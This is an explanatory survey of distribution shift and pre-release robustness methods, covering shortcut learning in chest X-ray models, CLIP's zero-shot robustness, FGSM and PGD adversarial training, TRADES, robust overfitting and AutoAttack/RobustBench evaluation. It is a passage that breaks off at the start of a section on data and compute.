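# Adversarial training, regularisation, and adapter and prompt tuning: preparing models before release for data they have not seen

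## What counts as an unseen distribution, and what can be done before release

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it later receives. A test on data from the training source is in-distribution, and a test on data from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers often cannot collect data from the place where a model will be used, so they try to prepare the model beforehand with three families of methods. Adversarial training uses inputs altered to mislead the model, regularisation adds penalties or constraints to training, and adapter and prompt tuning train a few parameters added to a large model that stays fixed.

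Chest X-rays are a well-documented example of the problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the second figure is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

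Much of the in-house score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network can identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on the in-house ones. When they differed tenfold, the in-house score rose but the Indiana score did not.

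### Ordinary training and its assumption

The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), takes n labelled examples (x_i, y_i) and looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction and ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The model can learn to use any feature that lowers the average, whether it is a shadow on the lung or a letter in the corner of the X-ray. Developers then measure the error on a held-out test set and treat it as an estimate of the error on future cases. This works only if future cases come from the same distribution as the test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all evaluation in machine learning rests on that assumption.

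DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used ERM to reproduce the COVID-19 detectors that other groups were publishing. The positive X-rays used for training came from one collection and the negative ones from another. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. When the researchers pasted the left/right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

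Some models perform well on outside data. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested a competition entry for detecting blood clots in the lungs on 1,038 patients in Dresden, and it reached an AUC of 0.94. They also cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 AUC or more.

### Five kinds of shift

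The simplest kind of unseen distribution is a natural change of source, where the data comes from somewhere else but nobody has tampered with it. Even a slight change can lower accuracy. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million for training. Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set by following the original method, using photographs from the same website and period and giving paid labellers the same instructions. Every model they tried lost accuracy on the new set, ImageNet-V2, mostly 11 to 14 percentage points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people score about equally well on both sets. The drop almost disappeared when Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, so a detail of data cleaning was enough to cause it.

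Recent models still fail on larger natural changes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, along with genuine photographs of similar subjects. The paper's detector, PE-518, averaged 95.00% balanced accuracy, which weights real and fake images equally, on eight earlier benchmarks, one of which had contributed training data. On the new collection it scored 60.55%. It labelled most images real, catching 23% of the fakes and raising almost no false alarms. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found a similar drop on fakes from 2024, with open-source detectors losing an average of 45% of their AUC on images and 50% on video.

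The second kind, corruption, means blur, noise, fog or heavy compression applied to existing images. ImageNet-C has long been the standard test. Whether its corruptions count as unseen depends on the model's training data, because web-scale training sets are full of blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions too odd to turn up online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Models whose scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C differed widely on this test, and the best of them matched or beat the best human observers.

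Sometimes the images look much as before and only the mix of subgroups changes. A retinal screening model in *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in testing but was right in 64.7% of 68 clinic cases. About 21% of the test images showed normal eyes, compared with 51% of the clinic cases, so a decision threshold suited to the test images flagged too many healthy eyes in the clinic. The change in mix was only part of the problem, because images of the same patient also appeared in both the training and test sets. To test for this kind of shift, researchers report accuracy for each subgroup and look at the lowest.

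A deliberate attack is different because someone searches for inputs that make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the model get it wrong, and the threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. Taori and colleagues, for example, allowed each pixel to change by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The standard test uses an algorithm to search for adversarial examples within the threat model. It reports both robust accuracy, the share of answers that stay correct under attack, and clean accuracy, the share correct on unchanged inputs.

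The last kind of unseen distribution involves new classes or tasks. The lung-clot model came from a competition that covered clots only down to a certain size of artery. In Dresden, 72 patients had clots only in smaller arteries, and the model missed 45 of these patients. Researchers test for this problem by withholding some classes during tuning, or by running a model zero-shot, meaning on a dataset it was not tuned for.

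The image test sets below appear throughout the literature. The sizes for ImageNet-R, -A and -C come from *STAMP* (2026), a study of predicting out-of-distribution performance without target data. The description of ImageNet-Sketch comes from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

| Test set | Contents | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
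| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs gathered by the original recipe | Natural |
| ObjectNet | Objects from 113 ImageNet classes in varied viewpoints and backgrounds | Natural |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artistic renditions, 200 classes | Natural (style) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | Natural (style) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong, 200 classes | Natural, chosen for difficulty |
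| ImageNet-C | 15 corruptions at 5 strengths | Corruption |
| LAION-C | 6 artificial distortions at 5 strengths, 16 broad classes | Corruption |

A leave-one-domain-out test uses data from several domains, which are sources or styles of data such as photographs, sketches or clip art. The researcher trains a model on all domains but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each domain has been left out once. This matches the goal stated in *CoDoL* (2025), a paper on prompt learning, which is to train on one or more domains and predict well on domains the model has never seen.

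### What "before release" rules out

Preparing a model before release means working without any data, labelled or unlabelled, from the setting where it will be used. This excludes domain adaptation, which trains on examples from that setting. Test-time adaptation, the subject of comparative studies such as *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), is also excluded because it keeps adjusting the model to inputs that arrive after deployment. The survey by Yang, Han and colleagues, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), draws a similar boundary, placing adversarial training under out-of-distribution generalisation and test-time training under domain adaptation.

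A less obvious way to stop target data from being unseen is to choose settings by looking at target scores. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) admit that they repeatedly checked full validation sets while developing CLIP, the image-text model explained below, and that this is unrealistic for a true zero-shot test.

### Three levers

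Before release, a developer can change the training inputs, for example by cropping, blurring or recolouring images, or by masking the corner of every X-ray. Adversarial training takes this furthest by minimising the loss on the worst input an attack can find. The weakness of these methods is that the developer has to guess how the data will shift. Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

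The developer can also add a penalty to the training objective, minimising the average loss plus a term λR(θ), where R measures an undesirable property of the model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The most common regulariser, weight decay, penalises large weights. Both X-ray studies used it at a strength of 0.0001, but their networks still found the shortcuts. More specific penalties target features that behave differently from one training domain to the next. These penalties have difficulty with data like the COVID-19 collections, where every positive case came from one source and every negative case from another. DeGrave and colleagues note that a method that removes all trace of the source cannot work there, because the source and the diagnosis coincide perfectly.

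Limiting which parameters training can change is an option only when there is already a good model to protect. Adapters insert small trainable modules into a frozen network, LoRA learns a compact update to its weights, and prompt tuning learns input vectors that steer it. The hope is that training on a small, narrow dataset will do less damage to general knowledge if it changes less of the model. Freezing the network is not enough by itself. DeGrave and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to frozen features from an ImageNet network, and the performance gap between old and new hospitals was no smaller.

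### Pretraining, fine-tuning and how CLIP classifies

The model worth protecting comes from pretraining, a first round of training on a large and general body of data. Fine-tuning is further training on the task at hand. In a typical case, the COVID-19 network started from ImageNet weights, its final layer of 1,000 outputs was replaced with one of 15, and the whole network was then trained on X-rays. This is full fine-tuning, because every weight may change. Linear probing trains only a new final linear layer on top of frozen features.

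CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can do without either. Radford and colleagues pretrained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. It has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. In each training step, the model receives N = 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of all N × N combinations. Minimising the loss raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N.

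To classify an image x, the user writes a short description t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP encodes the image and all the descriptions, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(I(x),T(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(I(x),T(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

I and T are the encoders, and τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. To classify images into a new set of classes, CLIP needs only new descriptions. It equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

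CLIP does poorly on kinds of data that were rare in its pretraining set. It scored 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is lower than a logistic regression on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the pretraining data and found almost nothing that looked like those digits. They concluded that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of generalisation by making nearly everything in-distribution.

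### Separating robustness from accuracy

A higher OOD score does not always mean a more robust model. On ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy follows the old test score almost exactly:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The later model is 28 points better on the new photographs, but both models lie close to the same line relating ordinary accuracy to OOD accuracy, so its ordinary score predicts its OOD score well.

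Taori and colleagues proposed to count only what lies above the line. They fit a baseline β to models without any special robustness training, so that β(a) is the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy a. Effective robustness is the remainder:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One scores 80% in-distribution and 75% OOD, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but the expected OOD scores on the ImageNet-V2 line are 68.6% and 79.7%, so the first model is 6.4 points above expectation and the second is 3.7 points below. Because a method could raise ρ while making a model worse on both tests, they also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method causes. A useful method improves both ρ and relative robustness.

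By this standard, most of the techniques in their collection did not improve robustness to natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, and even those gained little. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images at Google, was slightly below it. CLIP was the first clear exception. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), both CLIP models tested were well above the line on every natural ImageNet shift.

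That advantage is specific to natural shifts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) looked for accurate models that keep at least 90% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift. Three did so on natural shifts, all of them large image-text models, and none did on artificial shifts. The largest CLIP model they tested kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts and 68% on artificial ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models outside natural shifts.

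Effective robustness depends on a baseline that requires agreement about which test is in-distribution, but for a model that never trained on ImageNet, the ImageNet test set is itself a shift. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this by plotting the same models against two different in-distribution tests. Scores on outside data also can't show why a model succeeded. DeGrave and colleagues found that some of their network's shortcuts, such as how patients were positioned, also worked at the new hospitals, so part of its performance there was spurious too.

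According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models lose some of their effective robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet, but they still have more than models trained only on ImageNet.

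## Training on worst-case inputs: Madry's image classifiers

The effectiveness of adversarial training is limited by the attack that generates its training images. The first practical version used a single-step attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the fragility of neural networks to their nearly linear behaviour. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. Each shift may be too small to see, but an image can have many thousands of pixels, so the total can be large.

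The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to a network:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ is how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each pixel's rate and moves the pixel by the full ε in that direction.

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, recomputing the FGSM images as the weights changed. The error on FGSM images fell to 17.9%, and training of this kind also lowered the error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images.

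### Why one step was not enough

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. Accuracy against one-step attacks that changed pixels by 2 to 16 out of 255 rose from about 30% to about 74%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Almost all of this gain disappeared against an attack that took many small steps. The network classified 29.1% of images correctly when pixels could change by 2/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, compared with 23.3% and 0.7% for a network with ordinary training.

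Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM images could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its changes to an image, and the networks had learned to infer the label from those changes. The researchers called this label leaking and advised against testing with FGSM.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general explanation. One-step training can reach a low loss in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no small change to an image raises the loss much. Or its loss surface may become sharply curved around each training image, so that the gradient there no longer points towards a harmful change. This second outcome, called gradient masking, weakens the one-step attack but leaves the network as fragile as before.

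The ImageNet network showed signs of masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that its one-step changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with the changes found by a multi-step attack, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network. One-step changes computed on a different, undefended network also caused an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for changes computed on the network itself. As a remedy, they took some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network cannot distort. This helped against attackers who cannot see the model's weights, but not against a multi-step attacker who can.

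### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the property they wanted and chose the attack afterwards. A robust model should have a low loss on the worst input within the threat model, so they put the worst case into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

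The condition ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. In the inner maximisation, an attacker finds the most damaging change to each image, and in the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights that do well despite these changes. With ε = 0 the formula is ordinary ERM. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on that image.

The difficulty is that nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for one training image works as follows:

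1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the threat model. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, clip it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Hold the altered image fixed, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, and make an ordinary training update.

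Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π_ε is the clipping. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image.

PGD could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs, so a network trained against PGD would resist such attacks in general. Their evidence is experimental and does not rule out rare, isolated inputs with a much higher loss.

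Danskin's theorem partly justifies the weight update. Under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Deep networks do not strictly meet those conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

### A worked example

Take a linear classifier with two inputs, weights w = (2, −1) and no constant term. The input x = (0.6, 0.4) has the label y = +1. The margin y(w·x) measures how far the input lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and here it is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)) = 0.371.

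Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, with the first step starting from x itself to keep the arithmetic simple. The loss rises when the first input falls and the second rises, so each step adds (−0.04, +0.04).

| Step | Input after clipping | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.80 | 0.371 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.68 | 0.410 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.56 | 0.452 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.474 |

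The third step would give (0.48, 0.52), where each value is 0.12 away from its original, so the projection clips it to (0.50, 0.50). Further steps change nothing. FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step, because the gradient of a linear model has the same sign everywhere. Small steps are useful in deep networks, where the direction of the gradient changes as the input changes.

The margin has fallen by 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights: 0.1 × (2 + 1). This holds for every linear model, so the worst-case loss has an exact formula:

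$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)\Big)$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and b is the constant term. Adversarial training of a linear model is a form of regularisation because large weights raise the loss directly. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, one ordinary update on (0.6, 0.4) raises ‖w‖₁ from 3 to 3.006, but one update on the attacked input (0.5, 0.5) leaves it at 3.

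This penalty differs from the usual one on the absolute values of the weights because it is inside the loss. Once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, the loss is almost flat and the penalty nearly vanishes, whereas an ordinary weight penalty still applies. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well on MNIST with ε = 0.25, but an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was so strong that the network could not fit its training data.

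### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the MNIST network against 40 PGD steps with ε = 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps with ε = 8/255. The attacker in these tests knew all the network's weights.

| Test | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
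| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, so adversarial training made it much more robust with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. CIFAR-10 was much harder. Adversarial training lowered the same architecture's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the strongest attack still succeeded on more than half of the images. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

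MNIST is unusually easy because its pixels are almost all black or white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to one or the other gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures are a better guide to photographs, but they depend on what the attacker knows. When Mądry and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinarily trained copy of the network and then applied them to the adversarially trained one, it still classified about 86% of the images correctly.

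The size of the network mattered a great deal. A simple boundary may separate the training images, but separating the whole box of allowed changes around each image takes a more complicated one. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the width of their MNIST network. The smallest networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they assigned every image to the same class. As the networks got wider, the worst-case training loss fell. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide, and the 87.3% and 45.8% figures come from the wide one. Kurakin and colleagues had tried multi-step training on ImageNet a year earlier without success, and suspected that it might need much larger models.

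The method is also slow, because each attack step needs its own gradient computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed the original CIFAR-10 training at about 83 hours on a single graphics card. Cyclic learning rates and lower-precision arithmetic brought 7-step PGD training down to 69 minutes, with 50.7% robust accuracy.

Wong and colleagues also showed that one-step training can work after all. The deciding factor was where the attack started:

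| One-step training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Without a random start, FGSM changes each pixel by either 0 or exactly ε, so the network never trains on the changes in between. Even with a random start, too large a step has much the same result, because it pushes the changes to the limit of ε. In both cases robust accuracy collapses suddenly during training, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The best one-step version came within 5 points of PGD training in about a sixth of the time, but its success depended on the settings.

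### TRADES

Mądry's objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the robust error into two parts: the natural error, which is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong, and the boundary error, which is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

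$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

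The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is then 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. β multiplies the divergence. With β = 1 the divergence term is about twice the ordinary loss, but with β = 6 it is 1.36, about 13 times the ordinary loss, and dominates the training.

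A higher β therefore favours stable predictions over correct ones. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results (they write the weight as 1/λ):

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, the same range of β reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mądry's network scored 87.3% and 47.0% under the same 20-step attack. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions.

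The divergence term does not use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. But according to *THAT* (2021), when there are many classes, the term's value comes largely from classes with tiny probabilities, which matter little for the prediction. *THAT* compares internal features instead.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which a classifier cannot become robust to worst-case inputs without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

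*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) uses d = 100 and η = 0.3. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the label, but the average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses the sign of this average to predict the label is right more than 99% of the time, so it beats one that uses x₁.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.3y to −0.3y, which makes their average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same change cannot flip the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1. So x₁ is a robust feature, and the others are informative but non-robust. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

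Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this data has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The weak features contradict x₁ both in the 5% of clean cases where x₁ is wrong and in the 95% of attacked cases where x₁ is right. A classifier cannot tell these cases apart, so if it follows the weak features, it gets the clean ones right and the attacked ones wrong. The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

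More data does not help in this problem, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Photographs may not have this conflict, and *A Closer Look* notes that other researchers have doubted that they do. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the conflict for a family of simple models, in which the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features. It leaves open how to identify such features in practice and how to replace them without losing accuracy.

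Another explanation is that the training sets are too small. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, but finding it takes more examples than ordinary training does. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names insufficient data as a factor in the trade-off. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes one remedy, in which an ordinary model labels a large number of unlabelled images and the robust model trains on these together with the original data, for instance with the TRADES loss.

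The evidence partly supports this view. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench*, their public ranking of robust models, that extra data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 used extra data and a very large network to reach 92.2% clean and 66.6% robust accuracy, well above Mądry's model on both, and later models have scored higher still. So some of the accuracy lost in early adversarial training was not an inherent result of the method.

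But ordinary models also improve with more data. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST. With the full training sets, the robust models had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. This fits the gain Goodfellow found on MNIST and the small loss Kurakin found on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, helping models that overfit but hurting those that underfit.

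### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely does harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training is different. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and recorded the robust error on test images throughout. It reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same happened on other datasets:

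| Dataset | Change allowed per pixel | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

After the low point, the network is learning to resist attacks on its training images in ways that do not carry over to new images. Early stopping helps because it keeps the weights from before this happened. The developer measures robust error on a separate validation set during training and saves the version with the lowest error. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this in 2014, after noticing that adversarial validation error kept changing when ordinary validation error had levelled off. The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues took the minimum on the test set itself.

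Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress after Mądry's paper. The published robust error for TRADES, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. Plain PGD training reaches 43.2% if it also stops early. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They tried weight penalties, smoother learning-rate schedules and two common forms of data augmentation, and none did better than early stopping. Larger networks overfitted as well. Only additional unlabelled data led to better models at some points in training, and the results varied widely between epochs.

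More recent theory describes when overfitting does no harm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight them. In the paper's data model, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class and the rest contain noise. If the number of training examples multiplied by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough, and the attacks are small relative to the signal, the network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a low robust error on new data.

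With moderate attacks, the attention weights hardly move from their starting values, so the network behaves like a linear model. It can still generalise, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and more training steps. Once the attack is as large as the signal, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. In experiments on synthetic data with 2 to 22 training examples, the boundary between success and failure followed N × SNR² as predicted, and tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added noise gave consistent results. The proofs cover a two-layer network, so they do not predict when a full-sized one will start to overfit, but they suggest that harmful overfitting is a sign of too little data for the amount of noise. This is consistent with the gains from extra images.

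### AutoAttack and RobustBench

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds, because an attack can fail on an image even when a harmful change exists. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against 7 PGD steps and 45.8% against 20. The TRADES paper by Zhang and colleagues lists five earlier CIFAR-10 defences that had relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around the masking reduced their robust accuracy to between 0% and 15%.

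Part of the problem was that researchers chose the settings of the attacks used to test their own defences. An attack with a poor step size or too few steps can fail even when the model is vulnerable. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove that choice. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts a model as robust on an image only if all four fail.

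Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that stays the same when all class scores are multiplied by a constant, since such scaling can otherwise make gradients too small to use. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and it often works on models with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model and uses only its outputs, so gradient masking does not affect it. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

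Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, which had evaluated more than 120 models by 2021. Almost all of them had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported. The main CIFAR-10 ranking allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and a high score there does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of attack.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices when classifying, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard test for them is reliable. Such designs often make attacks harder to carry out without making the model much more robust. AutoAttack raises a warning when the accuracy it measures for an eligible model may be too high. Croce and colleagues then run adaptive attacks, designed for that particular defence, and invite other researchers to do the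 same. The ranking lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

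## How far more data and compute improve robustness

A classifier can need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In one version, the label y is +1 or −1, and each example x has d features. Feature j equals yθ_j plus random noise with standard deviation σ, where θ is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. The learner estimates θ by averaging y·x over its training examples and uses the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

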